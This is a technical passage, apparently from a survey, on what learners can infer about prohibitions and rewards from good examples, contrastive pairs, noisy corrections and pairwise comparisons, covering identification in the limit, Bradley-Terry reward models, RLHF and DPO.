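All these teachers answer truthfully. In *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) allow for errors and also study a weaker signal. Each observation is a pair of items, exactly one of which is acceptable, but the learner isn't told which. Every acceptable item must eventually appear in some pair.

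These pairs differ from an annotator's comparisons in two ways. A comparison shows which reply is better, as Li and colleagues point out, and these pairs don't. But each pair is guaranteed to contain one acceptable reply and one unacceptable reply, which a comparison may not. H-all also drops out of the model, because when everything is acceptable there are no such pairs to show.

A learner that sees the two items in each correction, but not which one is good, may never learn the rule. Suppose the teacher allows either only the even numbers or only the odd ones. A single good example would show which. But the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and so on fit both rules, so the learner can't identify the true one however many pairs it sees.

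Li and colleagues give the exact condition for identification when up to $k$ of the pairs are wrong, meaning that both items are acceptable or neither is, and the learner knows $k$. It has two parts:

- If neither of two candidates contains the other, then between them they must permit every item, and they must have at least $2k+1$ items in common.
- Every candidate must have a finite set of members from which each strictly smaller candidate lacks at least $2k+1$.

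When no pairs are wrong, $k$ is 0 and the second part is Angluin's tell-tale condition. The first part is then the only extra condition needed because the learner doesn't know which item in each pair is acceptable. If some item were forbidden under both candidates, the teacher could pair it with items that both allow, and pair the items that only one candidate allows with those that only the other allows, so every pair would fit both candidates.

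To choose between two candidates when up to $k$ errors are allowed, the learner needs at least $2k+1$ items that tell them apart. An item tells two candidates apart when it appears in a pair that one accepts and the other rejects. With only $2k$ such items, an adversary can make half of these pairs look like errors under the first candidate and the other half look like errors under the second. Each candidate then has only $k$ errors, so the learner can't rule out either one.

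Errors can also make undirected pairs do better than positive data, reversing the usual order. With the numbered actions and no H-all, if one entry in a stream of good examples may be wrong, the stream 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on is legitimate for every candidate. Under H-17, for instance, the entry 17 is the one mistake. The learner sees the same stream whichever candidate is true, so it can't succeed.

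Li and colleagues prove that, by counting, a learner can tolerate any finite number of wrong pairs here without knowing how many are wrong. If 17 is the only forbidden action, every correct pair contains it. The learner counts how many pairs leave out each number it has seen, and guesses the number with the lowest count. Suppose the pairs so far are {17, 4}, {17, 9}, {4, 212}, {17, 212} and {17, 30}, of which {4, 212} is wrong. One pair leaves out 17, three leave out 4, three leave out 212, four leave out 9, and four leave out 30. Further correct pairs never add to the count for 17, while the count for every other number grows without limit.

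Few classes tolerate errors this well. Li and colleagues show that a learner with no known limit on the number of errors can succeed only if no candidate in the class contains another. That rules out any class with both a strict rule and a looser one that permits everything the strict one does and more, which is where people most want corrections to help. For example, the strict rule might allow only the even numbers and the looser one everything except 1. The pair {3, 1} is correct under the looser rule but an error under the strict rule, which forbids both numbers. A learner that knows there are at most ten errors can discard the strict rule after the eleventh such pair, but without a known limit it can never be sure that the latest pair isn't just another error.

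Li and colleagues prove that if the total number of errors has no limit, any two candidates become indistinguishable, however slowly the permitted number of errors grows. For H-17 and H-18, the adversary almost always shows {17, 18}, which is correct under both, and very occasionally inserts {17, 1}, {18, 1}, {17, 2}, {18, 2} and so on. The inserted pairs that contain 18 are errors under H-17, and those that contain 17 are errors under H-18. The adversary can space these pairs as widely as it likes. Even if the permitted number of errors grows like $\log\log n$, which allows only about three in the first trillion pairs, the adversary eventually defeats every learner.

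The proof depends on an adversary that controls both the errors and the correct pairs, and that fills nearly the whole stream with one unhelpful pair. Human annotators certainly make more than three mistakes in a trillion judgments, but random errors are much less harmful. Suppose each pair independently has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. After a million pairs there will be about 100,000 errors, far beyond any $\log\log n$ limit, but 17 will still appear in about 90 percent of the pairs. The same counting method will find it unless some other number appears nearly as often. Li and colleagues leave the general theory of random pairs open, and expect to find a critical number of pairs below which identification fails and above which it succeeds.

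Gaps in the feedback are also easier to handle when they are random. In *Randomly Fallible Teachers*, Angluin and Slonim study a teacher who answers equivalence queries but fails to answer a random subset of the learner's questions about single items. The learner can still, with high probability, efficiently learn rules of the form "acceptable if it has all the features in at least one of these groups", as long as the fraction of missing answers stays below a fixed limit.

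Annotators' mistakes are correlated, though not adversarial. Collecting more judgments will average out errors caused by carelessness, but not errors caused by a shared misconception, because those are all in the same direction. If every annotator wrongly believes that action 17 is fine, more labels will only make the learner more confident that it is.

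## The case that good examples can be enough

Children learn to speak although adults rarely tell them which of their sentences are ungrammatical. Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *‘Ideal learning’ of natural language*, add that children seem unwilling to use such corrections even when they receive them. Many cognitive scientists took Gold's theorem to mean that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar. Chater (2004), in *What can be learned from positive data?*, objected that this argument proves too much, because it would apply to any learning from experience.

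Gold's setting assumes a teacher who defeats every learner by timing the examples to mislead it, which real demonstrators don't do. If they instead pick at random from what is allowed, a behavior's long absence from the examples is evidence that it isn't allowed.

### Absence as evidence

Suppose there are only 100 actions, and the demonstrator picks evenly among the allowed ones. Under H-all, each action has probability 1/100. Under H-17, each of the other 99 has probability 1/99. Every example other than 17 is therefore slightly more probable under H-17, and after $n$ such examples the evidence favors H-17 over H-all by

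$$\left(\frac{100}{99}\right)^n.$$

If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the odds in favor of H-17 reach 2 to 1 after 69 examples and 100 to 1 after 459, although nobody has marked anything as wrong. A single 17 would rule out H-17.

These odds apply only if the learner had the exception in mind before seeing the examples. If it considered 17 only because 17 was missing, the evidence is much weaker, since 459 draws from all 100 actions will miss about one action by chance. Suppose the learner gives H-all a prior probability of one half and divides the other half equally among the 100 possible exceptions. After 459 examples without 17, it finds H-17 and H-all equally likely, and it needs 917 such examples to favor H-17 by 100 to 1.

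How often 17 would appear if it were allowed matters even more. If that frequency is $q$, each example without 17 multiplies the odds that 17 is forbidden by $1/(1-q)$, so reaching 100 to 1 takes about $4.6/q$ examples. For an action that would turn up once in a million draws, that means 4.6 million examples. Labeling random draws took just as many. The practical advantage of marked errors is that people can search for errors deliberately.

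The learner can't work out $q$ from the examples. A demonstrator may avoid 17 because it is forbidden, because it is dull, or because they never thought of it. In the last two cases, the demonstrator would leave out 17 even if it were allowed, so $q$ is zero and no number of examples changes the odds. The calculation above assumes that the demonstrator samples evenly from whatever is allowed. Uneven sampling would also work, but only if the learner knows how uneven it is.

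### What the learner must know about the sampling

Horning (1969) turned this reasoning into a theorem in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*. Each of his hypotheses is a grammar with probabilities attached to its rules, so it specifies how often each sentence should appear as well as which sentences are allowed. The learner has an infinite list of grammars, each with a prior probability. After every new sentence, it guesses the grammar with the highest score, which is the prior times the probability of the examples under that grammar. It can do this in finite time because a grammar's score can never exceed its prior. Once the learner has found a grammar with a certain score, it can ignore every grammar whose prior is below that score.

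Horning proved that the chance of guessing any grammar but the best one shrinks toward zero as examples accumulate. The best grammar is the one with the highest prior among those that produce the right sentences at the right frequencies. Badly chosen priors only delay this convergence, as long as they give the correct grammar a probability above zero.

In one of Horning's examples, ten good strings are enough to overturn a hypothesis that none of them contradicts. The strings, such as "baa" and "abba", all have an even number of a's. The hypothesis is a "universal" grammar, the equivalent of H-all, that permits every string of a's and b's. A tighter grammar permits only strings with an even number of a's. Horning gets his priors from a random process that generates grammars, and the process is 256 times as likely to produce the universal one because it is simpler. But the universal grammar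 has four options at each letter and the tighter one has three, so if each grammar picks evenly among its options, every letter multiplies the odds in favor of the tighter grammar by 4/3. The ten strings have 32 letters in total, and $(4/3)^{32}$ is about 10,000, which makes the tighter grammar about 39 times as probable overall (Horning, who rounds a logarithm, gets 44).

Horning's theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution, which he called a "really strong condition". He thought this was almost certainly true of some data, such as photographs of particle tracks, and plainly false of others. The theorem also relies on each grammar having its own frequencies, and this assumption is essential.

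In a 1988 technical report, Angluin showed that random sampling does not help a learner that knows nothing about the frequencies. As Kalavasis and colleagues recount, she considered classes that lack the tell-tale sets described earlier. For any such class and any learner, some target and some distribution over the target's members leave the learner with at least a one-in-three chance of never settling on the right answer. Kalavasis and colleagues strengthen this result by showing that, with the same probability, the learner guesses wrongly infinitely often.

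An adversary who can't control the order of the examples can still control how rare each one is. Suppose H-all is true, but action 1 is so rare that the learner will probably guess H-1 before seeing it. Action 58 can be so much rarer still that the learner will probably guess H-58 before seeing it, and so on down the list.

A learner can get by with less than exact frequencies. Kapur and Bilardi (1992), in *Language Learning from Stochastic Input*, describe one that only needs to be able to compute a lower bound on how often each item would appear if it were allowed. The numbered actions, now infinitely many again, give an idea of why that is enough. Suppose the learner knows that action $s$, if allowed, has probability at least $p_s$ on each draw. It starts to suspect $s$ only after $n_s$ examples without it, where $n_s$ is large enough that

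$$(1-p_s)^{n_s} \le 2^{-s}.$$

The learner guesses H-s for the smallest number s it currently suspects, or H-all if it suspects none. If H-all is true, the expected number of actions it ever suspects is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. So it will almost surely suspect only finitely many actions, drop each one when that action eventually appears, and settle on H-all. If H-17 is true, the learner never stops suspecting 17 once it has started, and it settles on H-17. With a bound of one in a thousand for action 17, it starts suspecting 17 after about 11,800 examples.

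For a chatbot, this means somebody has to know roughly how often each kind of acceptable reply would appear among the demonstrations. That seems feasible for familiar kinds of reply, but it is much harder for kinds nobody has thought of.

### A limit on the total number of mistakes

Chater and Vitányi ask the learner to predict the next example rather than name the rule. They assume the examples come from some computer program that takes random coin flips as input. The learner averages the predictions of every possible program, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Let $K$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the examples with their true frequencies. The learner's probability for any sequence of examples is then at least $2^{-K}$ times the true probability, because that program is part of the average. So the learner's total prediction loss, measured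 in bits, is on average at most $K$ more than if it knew the true probabilities, however long the sequence.

Overgeneralizing uses up some of those bits. If the learner gives probability $\Delta$ to things that the rule forbids, it has only $1-\Delta$ left for what can actually happen, which wastes at least $\log_2 \frac{1}{1-\Delta}$ bits. Since the total waste is limited, so is the total probability that the learner ever gives to forbidden items. Writing $\langle\Delta_j\rangle$ for the expected amount at step $j$,

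$$\sum_{j=1}^{\infty} \langle\Delta_j\rangle \le K \ln 2.$$

(Chater and Vitányi print the looser bound $K/\ln 2$, but the steps of their proof give this one, which is about half as large.)

To apply this guarantee to the 100 actions, suppose H-17 is true and the learner starts out evenly divided between H-17 and H-all, so $K$ is 1 bit. If it acts by drawing from its own predictions, it takes action 17 once in 200 draws at first, then less and less often, and the expected total over an infinite run is 0.69. The expected total is still 0.69 if action 17, when allowed, would turn up only once in a million draws. The learner needs far longer to discover a prohibition on a rarer action, but it breaks the prohibition correspondingly less often in the meantime. This is probably the best argument for learning from good examples alone, and Gold's framework can't capture it because it doesn't take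 frequencies into account.

Chater and Vitányi acknowledge their idealizations. No computer can average over every program, the bound on forbidden items assumes error-free examples, and the results concern unlimited data. They also point out that a disagreement about a sentence ten billion words long would hardly count against their learner. That is reasonable for grammar, where a rule matters little if it almost never applies.

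With values, a rule that almost never applies may matter a great deal. If the shortest program that produces acceptable behavior is a million bits long, the bound allows nearly 700,000 forbidden outputs, and a clumsy sentence counts the same as a recipe for poison. Like the guarantee from Angluin's random checks, this one holds only while the learner faces the same situations as the demonstrator.

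### Acting well without learning the rule

Kleinberg and Mullainathan don't assume random sampling. Their teacher can order the examples as maliciously as Gold's, but the learner only has to produce new acceptable outputs. It can do this without finding out which action is forbidden, as the earlier rule of always choosing a number above the largest one seen showed.

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains their general method. At each step, the method takes the candidates that fit the examples so far and forms a chain in which each candidate lies inside the ones before it. It then outputs an unseen item from the last candidate it has reached in the chain. After enough examples, the target is permanently in the chain. Every later candidate lies inside the target, so any item the learner picks from one is acceptable.

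For the numbered actions, with H-all first on the list, the chain is H-all followed by H-s, where s is the smallest number not yet seen. Once the learner has looked far enough down the list, it therefore takes any unseen action except s. As before, s settles on 17 if H-17 is true and keeps changing forever if H-all is true. These endless changes made the learner fail when it had to name the target. Here it only has to stay inside the target, so guessing too small a set does no harm, and the changes only mean that it needlessly avoids one action at a time.

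If the list of candidates is finite, Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that the number of examples the learner needs can be fixed in advance. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) notes that this number depends on neither the true candidate nor the order of the examples. To see why, let $m$ be the largest number of items shared by any group of candidates that has only finitely many items in common. Once the learner has seen $m+1$ different examples, the candidates that fit them share more than $m$ items, so they must share infinitely many. The learner can restrict itself to these shared items and be right whichever candidate is true. For instance, if the teacher allows either all numbers or only even ones, the learner can stick to even numbers from the start, even though no number of even examples would tell it which rule is true.

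The method loses breadth, the share of acceptable outputs that the learner will produce. The loss was tiny for the numbered actions, but it is severe for some other lists. Suppose the list also contains, for any finite set of examples, a candidate that allows only those examples and the multiples of 10, another that allows only those examples and the multiples of 100, and so on. Even if the teacher allows everything, the method may keep switching to candidates with multiples of higher and higher powers of ten.

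The loss that Kalavasis and colleagues proved unavoidable for most lists follows from the difficulty of identifying the target. If a generator covered exactly the target, a learner could identify it by comparing each candidate with the generator's range, item by item, and discarding those that differ. But good examples don't make identification possible for those lists. The argument works for any generator whose range a program can check.

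Kalavasis and colleagues find that letting the generator miss a finite number of acceptable items doesn't help if it must also settle on a fixed range. The numbered actions example shows why their result needs the second condition. In that example, the chain method misses at most one action at a time, but if H-all is true, it never stops changing which action it misses.

Kalavasis and colleagues show that if breadth doesn't matter and the examples are drawn at random, then for any countable list, a suitable generator's chance of error falls exponentially or almost exponentially with the number of examples. Such a chatbot would refuse some harmless requests, which a developer might accept to avoid serious harm. But the learner can't tell when it has made its last mistake, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem for infinite lists doesn't limit how late that mistake can come.

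### Inferring rewards from demonstrations

So far, examples have only shown what is allowed. If the demonstrator has a goal, an example also shows what they chose over the alternatives, which carries information about the reward. To use that information, the learner needs an assumption about how demonstrators choose. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* lists several from the literature: the demonstrator gets the highest possible reward, falls short of it by no more than a known amount, or chooses partly at random, with better actions more likely. In the last case, the learner has to know how much randomness there is.

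Demonstrations in a single environment are still consistent with many different reward functions. If the learner assumes only that the demonstrator behaves optimally, a reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes all behavior optimal. Skalse and colleagues characterize the ambiguity that remains after unlimited demonstrations, and note that Amin and colleagues (2017) and Cao and colleagues (2021) reduced it by combining behavior from several tasks.

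A small example shows how a second task can help. A person can either stay put, for no reward, or take a path that pays $x$ immediately and $y$ at the next step. There is a 10 percent chance that the task ends before the second payment, so the path is worth $x + 0.9y$ on average. Suppose the logarithm of the odds that she takes the path equals its value. If she takes it 6.7 times as often as she stays put, then

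$$x + 0.9y = 1.9.$$

This fits both $x = y = 1$ and $x = 1.9$, $y = 0$, and watching her for longer won't show which is right. A version of the task that ends half the time before the second payment can. If she takes the path 4.5 times as often as she stays put in that version, then $x + 0.5y = 1.5$, and only $x = y = 1$ satisfies both equations.

To do this, the learner and the person giving the examples must both know the chance of the task ending. The learner must also know how random the person's choices are and be sure that she wants the same things in both versions of the task. Real people may choose in less orderly ways than the equations assume, and then the equations give the wrong rewards.

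### Inferring prohibitions from the paths people avoid

The learner can also start from a known goal and infer the rules that limit how people pursue it. Suppose a courier can take a ten-minute route or a fourteen-minute route to the same address, and takes the longer one. If couriers always take the fastest permitted route, something on the shorter one must be forbidden. The good example has in effect given the learner the same information as a correction marking the shorter route as an error. If the shorter route uses a bridge, a tunnel and a private road, and couriers use the bridge and the tunnel on other trips, the private road must be what is forbidden.

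This still works if couriers are only roughly efficient. Suppose that each extra minute makes a route less likely by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. If both routes were allowed, the courier would take the longer one on about one trip in 56. One such trip favors a prohibition by about 56 to 1, and two by about 3,100 to 1. In the case with 100 actions, it took 459 examples to reach 100 to 1. The courier's choices are more informative because the courier had a reason to take the shorter route, whereas the demonstrator had no particular reason to take action 17.

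Here the learner has to know the map and what the courier wants apart from following the rules. It also has to assume that the courier knew about the shorter route and broke no rules on the longer one. If the courier took the longer route for the view, the learner would wrongly infer that the shorter one was prohibited.

### Rare and serious prohibitions

Many of the most important prohibitions for a chatbot involve no such temptation. People who write demonstrations for a living don't want to explain how to make a nerve agent, so their work would contain no such explanations even if the rules allowed them. Here $q$ is close to zero, and the absence of these explanations is almost no evidence of a rule. But writers slip into flattery easily, so if thousands of demonstrations contain none, there is probably a rule against it. Ordinary demonstrations therefore teach prohibitions on common faults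 much better than prohibitions on rare disasters.

Developers can create the temptation themselves by asking demonstrators to respond to dangerous requests. Suppose demonstrators would comply with 90 percent of such requests if the rules allowed it. Then a refusal is 10 times as likely if the rules prohibit complying, and two refusals are 100 times as likely. These refusals are good examples, and nobody has to mark anything as wrong. But somebody has to think of the dangerous requests first, and marking errors has the same limit.

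Mistakes in the demonstrations are another difficulty, especially for rare actions. If an allowed action would appear once in a million examples, and demonstrators take forbidden actions by mistake equally often, then frequency can't distinguish an allowed action from a forbidden one. Demonstrations therefore need to contain fewer mistakes when the allowed actions are rarer.

A learner that can't determine whether something is forbidden can still act cautiously. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* points out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit the data and act as if it were the true one. It proposes choosing whatever has the smallest worst-case loss instead. If action 17 would gain 1 point if allowed and lose 1,000 if forbidden, a learner following this rule would avoid it.

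How much this caution limits the learner depends on what other information it has. If it can tell that only actions 1 to 100 could be dangerous, it can avoid the ones it hasn't seen and freely use every action above 100. If any unseen action might be the dangerous one, it can only repeat what the demonstrator has already done, which wouldn't work for a chatbot that has to write new replies. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner would keep trying new actions and make only finitely many mistakes, but even one mistake would be unacceptable for some prohibitions.

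## The case that comparisons determine the reward

When a demonstrator never takes an action, the learner can't tell whether it is forbidden, dull or overlooked. Comparisons let people judge that action directly. If they choose between it and another action often enough, and the Bradley-Terry model describes their choices, the learner can also find out how much worse it is.

The model gives the probability that people prefer output B to output A as

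$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_B-r_A)}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards. Dividing this by the probability of the opposite choice and taking the logarithm leaves only the difference in reward:

$$\ln\frac{P(B \succ A)}{P(A \succ B)} = r_B - r_A.$$

A developer can estimate the left side by repeating each comparison many times. If B beats A 73 percent of the time, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, and their scores differ by 1. If C beats B 88 percent of the time, their scores differ by 2. The learner can therefore score A, B and C as 0, 1 and 3. Scores of 5, 6 and 8 fit equally well, because the formula contains only differences.

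These scores predict that C will beat A 95 percent of the time, although nobody has compared the two yet. If people then compare them and C wins only 80 percent of the time, no scores can fit all three results, and the model is wrong about these people. Larger sets of outputs allow many more such tests. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that $n$ outputs form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, but the model has only $n-1$ free numbers to fit them. For 100 outputs, it has to fit 4,950 frequencies with 99 numbers.

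### Linking the outputs

The comparisons fix the scores up to one constant only if they link all the outputs, directly or through others. Suppose people compare A with B, and D with E, but never compare outputs across the two pairs. Adding 5 to the scores of both D and E wouldn't change the predicted result of either comparison, so the comparisons can't determine whether D is better than A.

Linking all the outputs takes only a small fraction of the possible pairs. A set of 1,000 outputs has 499,500 possible pairs, but randomly chosen pairs start to connect all the outputs at about 3,450. Fang and colleagues report that, as the number of outputs grows, a constant multiple of this threshold is enough to estimate every score accurately.

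With a finite number of judgments, the comparisons must also meet a condition that Ford proved in 1957. However we divide the outputs into two groups, each group must contain an output that beat one in the other. Otherwise, the best-fitting scores are infinite. If action 17 loses every comparison, for example, lowering its score always improves the fit. Developers can prevent this by penalizing extreme scores, but then the penalty largely determines how low action 17 scores. This matters because the worst outputs are the most likely to lose every comparison.

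Reward models compute scores from the text of a reply rather than storing a separate score for each one, so they can score replies that nobody has judged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that, in the simple case where the reward is a weighted sum of features, comparisons identify only the weights, or combinations of weights, that affect reward differences. Suppose one feature is whether a reply explains how to make a nerve agent. If no judged reply does, or if both replies in every pair do, that feature cancels out of every comparison and its weight could be anything.

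### The size of a difference comes from the noise

If people always chose the better output, the learner would find out how the outputs rank but not how much better one is than another. Skalse and colleagues point out the odd consequence that noisy comparisons are more informative than perfect ones. In the Bradley-Terry model, people make more mistakes when two outputs are close in value, so the learner can infer the difference in value from how often people make mistakes.

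The distances between scores matter when the learner can't be sure what its choice will lead to. Suppose A scores 0, B scores 1 and C scores 3, and the learner can either produce B for certain or take a gamble that leads to C half the time and A the other half. The gamble is worth 1.5 on average, so it beats B. If C scored only 1.5, the order of the three outputs would be the same, but the gamble would be worth 0.75 and B would be better. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank* that the order is enough when outcomes are certain.

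Because the distances between scores come from the noise in people's judgments, their scale also depends on that noise. If people judge more consistently, so that the log-odds of every comparison double, their scores will be twice as far apart even if they want exactly the same things.

A more serious worry is that consistency may not measure importance. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares a reply that corrects an obvious spelling error with one that corrects dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone prefers the corrected reply in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large. Preference datasets also usually contain only one judgment for each pair, so the developer doesn't see how often people prefer one reply to the other. The reward model has to infer the size of each improvement from judgments of similar pairs.

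Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method using only the winner of each pair can always find the model people would most want. In their example, one chatbot fixes a medical error, an improvement worth 100 points, and another makes two stylistic improvements worth 0.2 each. The second wins on two prompts out of three. Training does make trade-offs of this kind. In one of their runs, the fit to 27 percent of held-out prompts got worse while the overall fit improved. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) reaches a similar impossibility result and stresses that collecting more comparisons, or fresher ones, would not remove the problem.

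These theorems don't contradict the derivation above, which assumes that unlimited choices reveal exact frequencies and that the frequencies reflect how much people care. But the medical example is a good reason to doubt the second assumption where it matters most, in cases where everyone agrees.

As a remedy, Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to replace one reply with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. Each judgment took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than a plain choice. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56 percent less squared error than one trained on choices alone. This suggests that people can report something fairly stable that their choices leave out. However, nobody actually paid, and the test favored the first model because it had trained on the same kind of answer it was predicting.

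### One constant for each prompt

Annotators normally compare two replies to the same prompt. No comparison links a reply to a medical question with a reply to a request for a poem, so the rewards for each prompt include a separate unknown constant. If the reward model gives the medical reply 8 points and the poem 3, those scores are not evidence that the medical reply is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends evaluating a reward model by its predictions of new comparisons and the behavior it leads to, rather than by its raw scores.

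These constants are harmless in RLHF. Every version of the chatbot has to reply to each prompt, so adding 5 points to all the replies to one prompt raises every version's average by the same amount. The penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't depend on the rewards, so the same version still scores best.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state this as a lemma, and the formula for the best version shows it directly. If $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best version gives it with probability

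$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives one reply 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, their rewards are 1 and 3, and $\beta$ is 1. The two products are about 2.45 and 2.01, so the trained model gives the first reply 55 percent of the time and the second 45 percent. Adding 5 to both rewards multiplies both products by $e^5$, and $Z(x)$ by the same amount, so the percentages don't change.

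Because the constants don't matter, Rafailov and colleagues choose the one for each prompt that makes the reward equal to $\beta \ln(\pi^*/\pi_0)$. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of each human choice in terms of the chatbot's own probabilities, so developers can train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. This is simpler than RLHF, but it uses the same data and provides no further information about absolute quality.

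Comparing replies to different prompts would link the constants. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that this would also make annotations more accurate on average, since replies to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. But annotators would have to decide whether a good poem is better than a passable medical answer, and it isn't obvious what they should be judging.

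### What demonstrations and comparisons leave open

Skalse and colleagues examine the more general case of an agent that acts in several steps, and work out what remains ambiguous about the reward after unlimited data of each kind. If the demonstrator always acts optimally, the demonstrations show little beyond which actions are best. They show much more if the demonstrator sometimes errs, and errs more often when the options are close in value, though two ambiguities still remain.

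One is that reward can move between steps. In the earlier example of a path with two payments, the learner couldn't tell payments of 1 and 1 from payments of 1.9 and 0, because the second payment counted for only 0.9 of its value. This is an instance of *potential shaping*, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state $s$ and replaces the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

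where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Setting $\Phi$ to 1 at the state between the two payments, and to 0 elsewhere, turns 1 and 1 into 1.9 and 0. Potential shaping never changes which behavior is best, as long as the discount stays the same.

The other ambiguity concerns actions with uncertain outcomes, and it is more dangerous. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug that cures half of patients. If a cure is worth 10 and a failure 0, prescribing the drug is worth 5 on average. It is also worth 5 if a cure is worth 0 and a failure 10. Watching the doctor won't show which reward is right, but the difference doesn't affect what the learner should do as long as the drug stays the same. If an improved version cures 90 percent of patients, though, prescribing it is worth 9 under the first reward and 1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that a learner facing this ambiguity can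 end up with essentially any reward for actions whose chances of success have changed.

Comparisons remove this second ambiguity, since people can compare a case that ended in a cure with one that ended in failure. When people compare complete sequences of steps, with Bradley-Terry noise, their choices determine the reward except for a restricted form of potential shaping, which includes one overall constant, and the rewards of steps the agent can never reach. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) similarly concludes that, if people see everything that happened, these comparisons determine each sequence's total reward up to a constant, and therefore the best behavior. If people also compare fragments, including a single step against doing nothing, their choices determine the reward of every possible step exactly. Doing nothing has a reward of zero, which fixes the constant too.

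Skalse and colleagues use these results to rank sources of data. One source ranks above another if it can separate every pair of rewards that the other can, plus some that the other can't. Noisy comparisons of complete sequences therefore rank above demonstrations by a similarly noisy person. When two sources can each separate pairs that the other can't, combining them always reduces the ambiguity. If a source can't separate the rewards that some purpose requires, a better algorithm or more computation won't help, because the data don't contain the distinction.

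Uses of a reward can be ranked alongside the data sources, because each use needs only some of the distinctions between rewards. Finding the best behavior in the environment that produced the data needs so few that nearly every source is sufficient, including demonstrations. The exception is noiseless comparisons, which fail when outcomes are uncertain, as in the gamble between A and C. Comparisons have their clearest advantage over demonstrations when the environment changes, but even they provide no information about situations that were previously unreachable. Skalse and colleagues warn that the results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing every pair many times.

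### Measuring how much the ambiguity matters

Their test has only two outcomes. Either all the remaining rewards lead to the same result or they don't, and a trivial disagreement counts as a failure just as a disastrous one does. Lazzati and Metelli, in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, replace it with a number, which is how much a learner could still lose if it followed the cautious rule from the previous section. Let $L(r,x)$ be the loss from choice $x$ when the true reward is $r$. The smallest worst case over all rewards that still fit the data,

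$$\min_x \max_{r} L(r,x),$$

is what they call the uninformativeness of the feedback for that use.

Suppose outputs A, B and C have scores of 0, 1 and 3, and all the learner knows about a fourth output, D, is that it is no worse than A and no better than C. If the task is to pick the best output, the learner can pick C, which is at least as good as the others whatever D's score is, so the uninformativeness is zero. If the task is to estimate how much better D is than B, the answer could be anywhere from −1 to 2. The safest estimate is 0.5, which is wrong by at most 1.5. A learner that picked an arbitrary reward consistent with the data might answer −1 and be wrong by 3.

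Sometimes the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is one that the data rule out. If a reward is known to be either 0 or 10, guessing 5 limits the error to 5, although 5 can't be right. Lazzati and Metelli point out that this goes against the field's usual practice of looking only for rewards that fit the feedback.

The free constant makes some losses impossible to reduce. Suppose the learner can also refuse to produce anything, for a reward of 0, and the constant could be anything from −10 to 10. Then C's reward is between −7 and 13. Producing C could score 7 points less than refusing, and refusing could score 13 points less than producing C. Under the cautious rule, a learner that has to commit to one option produces C and accepts a possible loss of 7, which further comparisons among A, B, C and D can't reduce.

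### Worse is not the same as unacceptable

A comparison of two recipes for a poison still produces a winner, with no mark against either recipe.

The argument from labelled errors doesn't extend to RLHF, which learns from comparisons. Comparisons don't set the cut-off for acceptable outputs, so no number of them can show whether action 17 is forbidden or just worse than action 4. The monitor that Karbasi and colleagues built from labelled errors therefore can't work from comparisons alone, even with perfect data.

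Comparisons do greatly reduce the number of labels needed to learn which replies are acceptable. Without them, any subset of 100 replies might be the acceptable ones. Once the learner has the replies in order, only 101 possibilities are left, one for each place the cut-off could fall. It can then find the cut-off with at most seven good-or-bad labels instead of 100, by repeatedly asking about the middle reply in the remaining range. This works only if people rank every acceptable reply above every unacceptable one. If they sometimes rank a harmful reply above an acceptable one because it is more useful, no cut-off will separate the two groups.

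RLHF can also improve a chatbot without any cut-off. When $\beta$ is 1 and one reply scores 3 points higher than another, training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring reply relative to the other by about 20. This is useful when the starting model has a reasonable chance of writing an acceptable reply. If all its likely replies are unacceptable, training makes the least bad one more common.

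A comparison can provide something close to a negative label if it sets each reply against one whose quality people already know. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) define a reply as harmless if it beats a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". When annotators prefer the refusal, they in effect mark the other reply as an error. Subtracting the refusal's score from the reply's also cancels the unknown constant for the prompt, because both scores contain it. This works less well where refusing would itself be a serious mistake, for example when someone asks what to do about an overdose.

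A reference reply also makes it possible to require several qualities at once. Suppose one reply beats the reference 90 percent of the time on both harmlessness and helpfulness, while another beats it 45 percent of the time on harmlessness and 99 percent on helpfulness. Adding the raw Bradley-Terry scores, measured from the reference, gives both replies about 4.4 points, so the second reply's extra helpfulness fully makes up for its lower harmlessness. Wang and colleagues instead multiply the probabilities, which assumes that the judgments of the two qualities are independent. The first reply then has an 81 percent chance of beating the reference on both qualities, and the second has about a 45 percent chance.

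### Letting people reject every reply

Developers can also ask about acceptability directly. With the outside option from *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, the reward of a reply becomes the log-odds of choosing it over rejecting everything:

$$R(x,y) = \ln\frac{P(\text{choose } y)}{P(\text{reject all})}.$$

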